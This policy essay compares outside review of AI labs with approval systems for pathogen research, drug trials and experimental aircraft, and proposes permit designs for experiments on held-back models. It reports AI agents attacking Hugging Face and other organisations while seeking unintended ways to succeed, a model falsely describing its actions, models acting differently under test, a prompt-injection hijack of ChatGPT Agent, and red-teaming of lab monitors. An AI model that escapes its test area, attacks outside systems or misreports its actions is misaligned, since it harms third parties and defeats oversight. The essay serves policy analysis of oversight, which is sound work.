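METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk, with varying results. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from unredacted drafts, but it had to assume good faith for many claims and warned that its methods would not catch a developer trying to game the review. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a later report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought Anthropic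 had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. This is good evidence that METR will publicly criticise a company it depends on for access, although Anthropic remained free to keep its conclusion.

### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI gave outsiders much less time after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, but invited the three back twice to look at more data. They examined events between 26 June and 13 July, according to the version on Redwood's site.

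The investigators could not query the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it afterward, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was the right way to secure a dangerous model, but it meant that nobody could test what the model would have done under slightly different conditions. A developer that locks a model away after an accident needs a plan for giving outside researchers supervised access, or they can't run the most useful experiments.

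The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Much of this work went to a model that had played a minor part in the attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

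Even so, the visit produced information that OpenAI could use. The investigators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs in the agents' hacking exercises could not be exploited in the intended way, which may help explain why the agents looked for other ways to succeed. OpenAI also appears to have been fairly restrained with its redactions. Apart from redactions noted in the report, it removed nothing important to the conclusions. The three investigators had no authority over OpenAI's next experiments and could not extend their visit beyond six days.

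METR has also tested companies' defences before an accident. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents and reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026, before the similar exercise at OpenAI in October. Such testing is closer to reviewing an experiment beforehand, because the company can repair the monitor before it runs the next model. The company still decides whether to wait for the repair.

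### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test companies' models under voluntary agreements. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Government evaluators can draw on knowledge that private evaluators lack, particularly about weapons, and they don't need funding from the companies they test.

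OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how much such testers can find. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses websites on a customer's behalf, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with text that hijacked the agent. The attack worked about half the time and would have let someone remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

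CAISI's testing is a good argument for giving outsiders time, because a quick test might have ended when the flaws looked harmless. It is also an argument for finishing the tests before release, because CAISI used its early access mainly to learn how the system worked and carried out the later attacks on a product customers were already using.

The agreements let the institutes advise the company but not forbid a release or an internal experiment. In that respect, the institutes have no more formal power than METR. A company might still hesitate to ignore a government institute, since the government can pass laws and is often a customer.

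### How far OpenAI has carried out its pledge

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, and the terms differ a good deal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the organisations can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

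| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | A team of six spends four months assessing whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff the team may speak to |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
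| Goodfire | Analyses models' internal workings during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of the terms are reasonable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A stranger term lets Apollo publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, so the public could learn that information is missing without learning what it is.

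Thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots, the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and none of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That last omission seems the most serious, because Amodei had put this task first in his definition of an embedded evaluator. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of the research teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses.)

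OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans a second, longer assessment by Transluce in early 2027, so the access may improve. But people inside the company doubted it was trying very hard. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration, and all three regard the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. One recalled asking colleagues why OpenAI was still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had already promised it. "Nobody had a good answer," he wrote. The dismissals, justified or not, may make employees more careful about what they tell an outside assessor.

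OpenAI has thus carried out part of the pledge. Its assessors can see things that outsiders could not in 2025, but under the published terms none of them can veto a training run or an internal use of a model.

### Objections to relying on outsiders

One practical objection is that there aren't enough qualified people. Jacob Krell argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established process. He works for a company that sells security services, so he has some interest in a larger market for audits, but the arithmetic supports him. Anthropic had to review 141,000 evaluation runs to find the three organisations its models had attacked. If six evaluators each read 50 runs a day, they would need 470 working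 days. Reading a random sample wouldn't save much time. With three bad runs among the 141,000, the evaluators would have to read about 89,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

Outside experts don't have to repeat all the company's work. They can plant false incidents to test whether the company's monitors find them, or focus on the few experiments that could do the most harm. A rule that covers only models held back from deployment would need far fewer experts than one that covers every model. Even so, two or three companies running dangerous experiments at the same time could occupy most of the people who now do this work well.

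Evaluators also depend on the developer's goodwill, which is a harder problem. Anthropic gave METR better access five months after METR had publicly criticised its risk report, which suggests that an evaluator can be honest without losing access. But this is one company and one evaluator, and the public might not hear about it if a company quietly chose not to invite an evaluator. A legal right of access would solve much of this problem, and Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators.

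Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. An evaluator may learn how to build a weapon or train a better model, which makes it a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. Having evaluators work on the company's premises reduces this risk. Findings can also go to officials without being made public. METR's full report on Anthropic could go to a regulator or a parliamentary committee, and thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for it. Giving the report to an appropriate regulator would also satisfy the 2023 condition that findings reach either the public or such a regulator.

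Outside review delays work, including some that would make models safer. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, during which the company finished training at least one new model. If a company brings in new reviewers for each model, they may still be learning how its systems work when the company moves on to the next one. Embedded evaluators reduce the delay because they already know the systems and can read a plan while staff are writing it. A few weeks' delay also matters less for a held-back model than for a product about to go on sale.

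Experts may lend a company credibility without gaining any power. A press release about outside assessors can reassure customers and lawmakers even if the assessors can see very little. METR has tried to correct the impression that it officially oversees all the companies and would warn the public of anything alarming. Evaluators can protect themselves by publishing the limits of their access alongside their findings, as METR does, and by leaving if those limits become too restrictive. But if they leave, the company might replace them with a more agreeable group.

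### How advisers stop drug trials

Medicine has long used outside experts to oversee experiments. Before research on people starts, an ethics committee reviews the plan. In the United States, these committees can refuse permission and can later suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. In many large drug trials, a separate data monitoring board, usually made up of doctors and at least one statistician, follows the results as they come in. The board can recommend that the sponsor, typically the company developing the drug, continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor normally makes the decision, but the board's recommendation can lead it to end the trial.

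Sponsors tend to follow this advice even when doing so is very expensive. In December 2006, the board for a trial of Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 patients reported 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. It recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer did so and abandoned the drug within days. A sponsor that ignored such a warning would still need a regulator to approve the drug, and would have to explain itself to ethics committees and the patients' doctors. METR can't count on comparable outsiders to act on its recommendations.

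Sponsors usually pay the members of the boards that monitor drug trials, so payment by the company doesn't necessarily destroy an expert's independence. The members have no financial stake in the drug, and a written charter sets out their role before the trial begins. They also see the results for each group while the sponsor does not, which makes it difficult for the sponsor to hide bad results. AI developers, however, see everything first and decide how much to show evaluators.

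A developer could copy much of this for a model it has held back. It could appoint a small board before the experiment, send the logs to the board and its own staff at the same time, and agree in writing on events that would lead the board to recommend stopping, such as any contact with an outside computer. But if the model might cause a catastrophe, the board would have to act on near misses, whereas a drug trial's board can wait until deaths in one group clearly exceed those in the other. The developer could dismiss each near miss as a false alarm.

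## Approval before experiments in biology, medicine and aviation

The board that monitors a drug trial can only advise the company to stop it. The US government has more control, because the company has to notify it before the trial starts and wait in case it objects. Biologists and aircraft builders also need official permission for some experiments, and Anderljung and colleagues cited both fields when they argued for regulating AI before deployment. The table gives the American rules as of late 2026.

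| Field | What needs permission | Who decides | Time limit | If no answer comes | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | Three kinds of experiment on listed pathogens and toxins | A federal agency | None in the rule | The experiment stays forbidden | The agency can revoke its approval or the laboratory's registration |
| Recombinant DNA | Much of the work that joins genes from different sources | A committee at the institution, and a federal agency for the riskiest work | None nationally | Work that needs approval has to wait | The institution can halt the work, and the agency can withdraw funding |
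| Research that might make pathogens more dangerous | Federally funded projects | The funding agency, on a review body's advice | 90 days "to the extent practicable" | The project gets no money | Researchers have to halt, and the agency can withdraw funding |
| First human trials | Giving people an unapproved drug | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 30 days | The trial may begin | The FDA can impose a clinical hold |
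| Experimental aircraft | Flying an aircraft without a standard certificate | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or a person it appoints | None in the rule | The aircraft stays on the ground | The FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate |

### Select agents

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government has listed because they could severely threaten people, animals or plants. They include the anthrax bacterium and the poison ricin. A laboratory must register before possessing one, and the FBI checks the records of everyone who would have access.

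Registration is not enough for three kinds of experiment. eCFR's *Restricted experiments* (2005), the online text of the regulation, requires specific approval to:

- make an agent resistant to a drug, if the agent isn't known to acquire the resistance naturally and the change could make a disease harder to control
- make DNA containing the genes for the deadliest toxins
- combine the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 so that one gains the other's genes for causing severe disease.

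The second item covers toxins that kill half the test animals at a dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, or 7 micrograms for a 70-kilogram animal. Only botulinum toxin currently meets this threshold.

An applicant has to describe the purpose of the experiment, the genes and organisms, the containment, any work on animals, and the amount of toxin it expects to make. Researchers often add a drug-resistance gene to bacteria as a marker, so that the drug kills any bacteria that failed to take up the new DNA. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Restricted Experiments Guidance* (2013) asks applicants to explain why a safer marker wouldn't work. A developer could similarly have to explain why a weaker AI model wouldn't work in place of a held-back one.

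The rule also bars anyone from keeping the product of an experiment without approval, even if another laboratory made it abroad. Researchers must describe any intermediate strains they will create, and add the restricted ones to the laboratory's inventory if they go into long-term storage, which can mean as little as 30 days without use. AI developers have much the same problem with copies of a model saved during training.

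*Review of Restricted Experiment Requests, Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, by Smith, Gangadharan and colleagues, describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles applications for restricted experiments that concern human health. A committee of scientists from several federal agencies reviews unfamiliar requests and advises the head of the CDC's select agent division, who decides. If the committee has already considered a similar request, the head can rely on that precedent. Approval applies to one laboratory and one lead scientist, so another team can't use it for the same work.

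The figures for 2014 to 2021 come from Smith and colleagues, who all worked for the division. Aftergood (2015) reported those for the earlier period.

| Period | Requests | Actually needed approval | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2013 | 618 | 91 | 31 | 60 |
| 2014–2021 | 113 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Most applicants did not need permission, so the CDC spent much of its effort telling people whether the rule applied to them. When it did, approval depended almost entirely on the kind of experiment. Over the two periods, the CDC approved all 42 applications to work with toxin genes, but only one of 69 to study or create drug resistance. That one involved monkeypox samples that resisted a new antiviral drug. Reviewers allowed it because there were few other treatments and the study would help establish how well the drug worked.

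In the eight later refusals, they thought the risk would be out of proportion to the knowledge gained, even under the strictest containment. So the same procedure was a near-ban on one kind of experiment and a check on precautions for another.

Requests fell sharply between the two periods. Smith and colleagues think laboratories learned which experiments the rule covers. Some scientists may also have dropped projects that they expected the CDC to refuse, but we can't tell from these figures.

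The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture, had 230 registered organisations in 2024. It carried out 196 inspections that year and suspended none of the organisations. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses, eight of which resulted from poor records. They also reported 273 releases, which include spills and needle injuries, but none made anyone ill. Registered organisations reported 83 of the releases. The rest came from places such as diagnostic laboratories, where staff may handle a patient's sample before discovering that it contains a select agent.

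Inspectors have missed serious failures. A researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a select agent in 2006, and the university didn't report it. A watchdog group uncovered the case the next year through a public records request. The CDC then suspended the university's select agent research, and the university paid a $1 million fine. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax samples for about a decade. Staff had wrongly classed the samples as dead, so the controls on live anthrax didn't apply to them.

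The programme is also limited to certain agents. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties beyond this programme. The government can be slow to add experiments to the restricted list. It added the SARS combination in November 2021, nearly two years into the COVID-19 pandemic.

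### Recombinant DNA

Restrictions on the first two kinds of experiment began as a voluntary moratorium. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues to postpone two kinds of these experiments. One was giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Researchers generally complied, although nobody had evidence that such experiments had hurt anyone.

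About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued its Guidelines in June 1976. The Guidelines set four levels of physical containment, required some experiments to also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and prohibited a few others.

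NIH also supported research into whether the danger was real. In a maximum-containment laboratory, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria rarely or never infected the mice, although the virus itself infected them easily. Other studies suggested that the standard laboratory bacterium was too weak to start an epidemic. NIH relaxed the Guidelines in stages from the end of 1978, and within a few years local committees were handling most reviews.

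The Guidelines still sort experiments by risk. NIH must approve the riskiest ones. A committee at the institution must approve a larger group before the work starts. For a third group, researchers only have to notify the committee when they begin, and many routine experiments are exempt. Reviewers therefore don't have to read thousands of harmless plans, as they would if the 2023 AI proposal's phrase "any further experimentation" were taken literally.

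NIH requires the institutions it funds to follow the Guidelines (NIH, 2026). Companies without NIH money could ignore them, though many chose to comply. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard University and had a panel of residents study the question. The residents were not biologists, but after several months of hearings they recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. In 1977 the city made the Guidelines binding on everyone in Cambridge, including companies without NIH money.

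Losing funds can still be a severe penalty. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat patients in Italy and Israel with recombinant DNA before his university had approved such a trial. Going abroad let him avoid the delay at home. NIH took away some of his grants, but only after he had treated the patients.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes replacing the Guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, including natural pathogens, and removes "red tape" for low-risk work. Institutions would have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. They would have to publish a current list of their committee's members instead of sending NIH one every year.

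### Research that could make pathogens more dangerous

Select agent rules apply to particular organisms, while other policies cover what an experiment might turn an organism into. In 2011 two research teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a rough substitute for people. Supporters hoped the work would help them recognise dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared that there would be an accident or that somebody would copy the work.

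After several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding in October 2014 for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them. Five of the ten concerned MERS, a respiratory disease related to SARS, for which scientists needed suitable laboratory animals to test treatments and vaccines. The pause had therefore also delayed work on protecting people from these viruses. It lasted just over three years.

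In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review framework to replace it. NIH or another funding agency had to refer a proposal if it expected the work to create or use a pathogen with enhanced potential to cause a pandemic. A departmental committee then weighed the benefits and risks and advised the agency. By 2021 the committee had reviewed only three projects. The public did not learn that the committee had approved two influenza projects until journalists reported it in 2019, and the department didn't publish the committee's membership.

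There may have been few referrals because few projects were dangerous, but the funding agencies also decided which projects to refer. NIH decided that a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan on bat coronaviruses, did not need the committee's review, but it required the group to report immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The stopping rule was clear on paper, but it depended on the researchers to report when they had reached the limit.

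Boston University's work on COVID-19 exposed another gap in 2022, because the duty to seek approval depended partly on who had funded which parts of the research. The university's researchers gave the original virus the spike protein of the Omicron variant, and the new virus killed 80% of the mice they infected. The original virus had killed all the mice infected with it, so one could argue that the experiment produced a less dangerous virus. The university said that it hadn't needed NIH's clearance because NIH had not directly paid for the experiments. NIH looked into the matter because it had funded some of the group's tools, so each side had some basis for its position.

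The government tried to simplify all this in a policy issued in May 2024, which gave institutions a year to prepare and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) refers to notices from May and June 2025 in which the agency began to implement the order.

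The replacement policy, dated 20 July, came more than ten months late (United States Government, 2026). It lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species. Research is "dangerous" if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes, and also "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies are not allowed to fund it. If an outcome is only possible, the project counts as *potential* dangerous research, and an agency may fund it after a new review body has examined it.

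The review body's task is to make sure that a project isn't a dangerous experiment, not to license those that are. Before the body sees a proposal, the lead scientist has to make a written declaration about the risk. A committee of at least five people at the institution then helps prepare an assessment of risks and benefits, and a plan for changing the experiment so that it can't become dangerous. The body should answer within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases. It has to name its members, who may not have conflicts of interest, and report on its recommendations every year. These rules address the secrecy of the 2017 system. The policy calls the body "independent third-party", although the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it.

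A scientist whose project unexpectedly starts to look dangerous must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to report it, both the scientist and the institution can lose federal research funding for up to five years. The review body may also check up to 25% of the declarations in which scientists state that their work is not covered. These checks help address the referral problem, because under the 2017 framework a project that nobody referred went unnoticed.

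The definition is still hard to apply. The policy does not define "substantial risk", and "negative societal consequences" can include trade losses. It also calls for weighing possible medical benefits against those consequences, so how an experiment is classified may depend partly on how useful it is. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. A list of named agents is easier to follow but does not cover anything left off it.

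The suspension that began in May 2025 continues for potentially dangerous research until agencies issue guidance and set up the reviews. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November 2026 as the scheduled start, about 18 months after the executive order. It also quotes experts who worry that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Some suspended projects may turn out to be permissible, but their researchers could not get a decision before the reviewing body existed.

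### First trials of a drug in people

A company that wants to give people a new drug files an investigational new drug application with the FDA. The application includes results from animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, the doctors' qualifications, and the trial plan, including the doses. The FDA has 30 days to review it. The trial can begin if the FDA doesn't object and an ethics committee has also approved it.

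The FDA can object to a trial by imposing a clinical hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, the doctors are unqualified, or the application contains too little information to judge the risk. It can also put a hold on a trial already running. During a hold, the FDA's silence no longer counts as consent, and the company has to wait for permission to proceed. In 2013 the FDA put roughly one in ten new applications on hold.

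Reviewers can rely on established methods. To choose a first dose, for example, a company may begin with the highest dose that caused no harm in rats, say 50 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing by 6.2 adjusts for the difference in body size between rats and people and gives about 8 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing again by a safety factor of 10 gives 0.8, or 48 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person. A reviewer can check each step and ask for a larger safety factor if the drug works in an unfamiliar way.

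These methods sometimes fail. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody, in a trial that British regulators had approved. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated. All six men suffered multiple organ failure, though they survived. Staff had given the men the drug about ten minutes apart, so the last man received it before anyone could see how badly the first would react. European regulators afterwards advised companies to leave more time between the first volunteers. This precaution is easy to take, and it would have protected the other five men even though everybody had misjudged the drug.

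The FDA's critics usually complain about delay. FDA (2026) acknowledges that first human trials may take up to two years to complete in the United States, and that companies complete them much faster in China and Australia. A 30-day review is only about 4% of two years, so most of the time must be spent on other things, such as running the trial. The FDA is now testing a system in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. It hopes to find problems earlier and impose fewer holds, but it may also find it harder to reject an application it has helped to shape.

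### Experimental aircraft

An aircraft normally needs a certificate showing that it meets safety standards before anyone may fly it. A new design can't meet this requirement, because some of the evidence comes from flying it. The FAA therefore issues experimental certificates for purposes such as research, crew training, and flying home-built aircraft.

The application identifies the aircraft and states the purpose. For research flights, the applicant also gives the expected number of flights or the time they will take, and the area where they will happen. An FAA inspector, or a private expert the FAA has appointed, examines the aircraft and sets operating limits. The pilot has to stay inside an assigned test area until flights show that the aircraft is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics. For a home-built aircraft, this first phase has traditionally lasted 25 or 40 flight hours,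 depending on whether the FAA has certified its engine and propeller. The pilot may not carry paying passengers and normally has to avoid densely populated areas. Anyone on board has to know that the aircraft is experimental.

The certificate does not show that the aircraft is safe. The limits mainly protect people on the ground, while those on board accept a higher risk because the system is meant to let people test unproven machines. In 2011, home-built aircraft made up about 10% of the American non-airline fleet but had 21% of its fatal accidents, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes.

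The FAA also issues experimental permits for reusable rockets, and one case shows how a deadline can weaken a review. In October 2014 the rocket plane SpaceShipTwo broke up over California during a test flight, killing the co-pilot, who had unlocked part of the tail too early. The NTSB found that its builder, Scaled Composites, had not guarded against a single human error destroying the craft. FAA rules required the company to analyze such errors, but the agency, having noticed that the analysis was inadequate, waived the requirement without making sure that other precautions would compensate. Some FAA staff told investigators they had felt pressure to approve permits within the 120 days the law allowed.

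### How far AI experiments are comparable

A model's weights are harder to keep track of than a pathogen. An inspector can compare the vials in a freezer with an inventory, and a thief has to carry a vial out of the building. One vial is enough because pathogens multiply, but growing them takes a laboratory and some skill. Weights are a file that a thief can copy over a network, and an inspector who finds one copy can't tell how many others exist. The computers needed to run a very large model are easier to count, so an authority could probably keep a better record of where a developer runs a held-back model than of where copies of it are.

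A drug application covers one substance, a stated dose and a particular group of volunteers. A general-purpose model's use isn't defined that narrowly, but a single experiment on it can be. Experimental aircraft are the closest precedent, because the FAA limits what the pilot may do and doesn't first have to decide that the aircraft is safe. Unlike an aircraft, however, a model may look for ways to leave its test area, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

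The fields also differ in what happens when an authority doesn't reply. Letting drug trials start unless the FDA objects is tolerable partly because a bad drug harms the people who take it, and a later hold can protect everyone else. A hold can't recall a virus that has begun to spread, so it makes sense that restricted experiments stay forbidden until the CDC answers. A stolen or escaped model would be more like the virus than the drug. The drawback of requiring an answer is that an understaffed authority can stop research by not replying, as happened to the pathogen projects that waited for a review body. The SpaceShipTwo case suggests that a deadline alone would be a poor solution.

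Funding conditions would have little effect on the leading AI developers, which rely mainly on private money. The rules on select agents, drugs and aircraft rest on laws that apply regardless of who funds the work. According to a footnote in the 2026 pathogen policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research will take new legislation. Until that legislation passes, institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy.

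Reviewers of AI experiments would also have less science to draw on. The CDC's committee knows which antibiotics doctors use against a disease, so it can tell whether resistance to one of them matters. Nobody can estimate with similar confidence whether a model will escape from a sandbox. Biologists were in a comparable position in 1975, and they handled it well by starting with strict rules, measuring the danger and relaxing the rules as results came in. However, they could keep using the same weakened bacterium for years, so the evidence of its safety stayed relevant. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may have abilities the old one lacked. Unlike a bacterium, it may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

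The pathogen rules also leave out much of what an AI model could do in biology. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new pathogens, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. A federally funded laboratory can therefore ask an AI model to design a virus that might be dangerous without a review, although it needs one before making the virus. The White House is to convene a group of agencies to monitor such computational research.

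## How an approval requirement for AI experiments could work

Anyone designing a permit system for experiments on models withheld from deployment has to decide which work needs permission, who reviews applications, how much evidence reviewers need, and whether an application is approved if the authority doesn't respond. A hypothetical application makes it easier to compare the options.

Suppose a company has held back a model because it is too good at cyberattacks. In tests, the model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Eight researchers want to spend three months studying what happens inside the model when it gives these false accounts. They would feed it fixed texts and record its activations, the numbers each layer produces. The model would have no tools or network connection, so it couldn't act on outside systems.

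This is the least dangerous kind of experiment, but staff still have to decrypt the weights, and the researchers may want to go further once they have the model running.

### What triggers the duty to apply

In the 2023 proposal, restrictions begin when somebody judges a model too risky to deploy. If a law used that trigger, a company could avoid needing a permit by not testing its model properly. The trigger should therefore be something officials can establish without first finding the model dangerous.

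Anthropic's June 2026 framework for legislation would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer also earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters would exceed the computing threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

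A law could require dangerous-capability evaluations of every such model and apply the strictest rules until the company completes those evaluations, so skipping them would prolong the restrictions. The law would have to permit the first evaluations in advance, because the restrictions would otherwise block them. A company could still test badly, so officials would have to repeat some of the tests.

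Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, opposed California's SB 1047, an earlier attempt to regulate models in this way. He argued in 2024 that laws should target harmful conduct rather than models. This is a good argument about released models, because the amount of computing used to build a general-purpose tool is a poor guide to what a customer will do with it. The argument is weaker for a held-back model, which might cause harm during an experiment that nobody intended to be harmful. Punishing the conduct afterwards would also do little good if the harm were catastrophic.

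The approval requirement should also cover copies and altered versions of the model, since further training could otherwise turn a restricted model into an unrestricted one. Whoever will run the model, including an outside testing firm, should apply for approval, and one named scientist should be responsible for the work.

### The file, the reviewers and the standard of proof

The application should contain a safety case for the experiment, earlier test results, a list of past incidents, and any objections from outside experts. It should also identify the exact model. A company can do this with a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if even one weight is altered. An inspector can later calculate the hash of the model on the cluster and compare it with the one in the permit. If the team has trained the model further, the hashes won't match, and it needs a new permit.

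The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that paperwork like this would constrain developers. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he considers the real one. Developers could likewise write one set of documents for a permit authority and work from another. The authority should therefore ask for the documents that staff use to run the experiment and treat any departure from them as a breach of the permit. Inspectors would also need to make some unannounced visits.

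Many officials know less about frontier models than the applicants for approval do. In the essay accompanying Anthropic's June framework, Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He suggests that either a government agency or private bodies licensed and inspected by the government could do the testing. Private bodies could hire specialists more easily. To keep companies from picking lenient testers, the authority could assign the private bodies itself and pay them from a fee charged to every applicant.

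Some of the review needs only ordinary skills. A network engineer can check whether a cluster is connected to the internet. Predicting what a strong model will do when it can act is harder, and an agency can't solve that problem by hiring, because the developers can't predict it reliably either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers contested judgments unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. He would still rather have a government that can block dangerous work than trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

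An authority that can't yet judge individual cases could start with a simpler rule. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones, as its first option because it is the easiest to carry out. An equivalent rule for held-back models would forbid further capability training but allow studies like the invented example.

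Reviewers can ask how much risk an experiment adds, but not for proof that it is safe, since even storing the model carries some risk. Suppose that loading the weights on an isolated cluster for three months raises the chance of the $100 billion disaster in the earlier example by 0.02 percentage points. The added expected harm is $20 million, and research on deception in AI could well be worth more. If a series of hacking exercises on the same model raised the chance by 0.5 percentage points, the added expected harm would be $500 million.

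These probabilities are guesses, so the reviewers should work from the pessimistic end of the plausible range. If the study might add ten times as much risk as the company thinks, the study has to be worth $200 million. The company should have to supply the evidence, because it has the model and the reviewers don't.

### One application under three designs

The burden of a permit system depends heavily on how many applications arrive and how many the authority can read. Suppose 40 plans arrive each month and the authority can read 25 of them thoroughly. Ten of the 40 would let the model act or become more capable, and the other 30 resemble studies of activations. Suppose also that one plan in 20 has a serious flaw, and that reviewers find 80% of these flaws in the plans they read thoroughly.

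Under the first design, the company gives notice of an experiment and may start it after 30 days unless the authority objects, as with new drugs. The authority reads the 10 riskier plans first, then 15 of the others. Under the second, as under the rule for select agents, every experiment needs the authority's approval before it starts. Under the third, the authority licenses the whole laboratory and gives it standing permission for low-risk kinds of experiment. The laboratory reports these experiments when it starts them, and each month the authority checks 15 of those already reported. Riskier experiments still need individual permission.

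| | Notice and waiting period | Case-by-case permission | Laboratory licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the authority doesn't answer | The work may start after 30 days | The work stays forbidden | Low-risk work can start anyway; the rest stays forbidden |
| Delay to the three-month study | 30 days | About 110 days, once a backlog has built up for six months | None, if the laboratory already has its licence |
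| Flawed plans that nobody catches, per month | 1 | 0.25, among the 25 plans decided | 1, of which 0.1 are riskier plans |

Requiring permission for each experiment catches the most flaws but creates a queue. If 40 plans arrive each month and reviewers decide on 25, the backlog grows by 15 a month and reaches 90 after six months. A new applicant then waits 3.6 months, longer than the study would take. By the time the researchers begin, the company may have replaced the model they wanted to study.

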